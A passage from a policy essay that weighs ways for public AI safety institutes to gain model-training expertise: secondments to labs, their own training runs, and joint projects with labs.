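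Unlike an embedded evaluator, a secondee would share the lab's work and so would learn more. The objection about speeding up the lab would apply again, though for a shorter time. The secondee would also have a conflict of interest, because they couldn't fairly assess a run they had helped to manage. An institute would probably have to assign them to other companies' models afterwards, and the first lab might then worry that they would reveal its secrets.

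A public team doesn't depend on a lab's permission. The final training of Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million in chip time, around 3% of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget. Salaries and earlier experiments would cost considerably more, but an institute of that size could afford a run like this every year or two. Several people would learn together and could teach their successors. They might also leave for better-paid jobs, as the senior Olmo researchers did, and the public would have paid to train people who now work for a lab. Publishing everything would help other researchers most, though a government worried about proliferation could keep some methods private.

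Joint projects are the easiest to arrange, and some have already happened. For example, AISI worked with Anthropic on the poisoning study, which required 72 pretraining runs. A partner's staff learn more if they launch some of the runs themselves and take turns monitoring them. This is a small burden on the lab when the models are small, and it could be a condition of the agreement.
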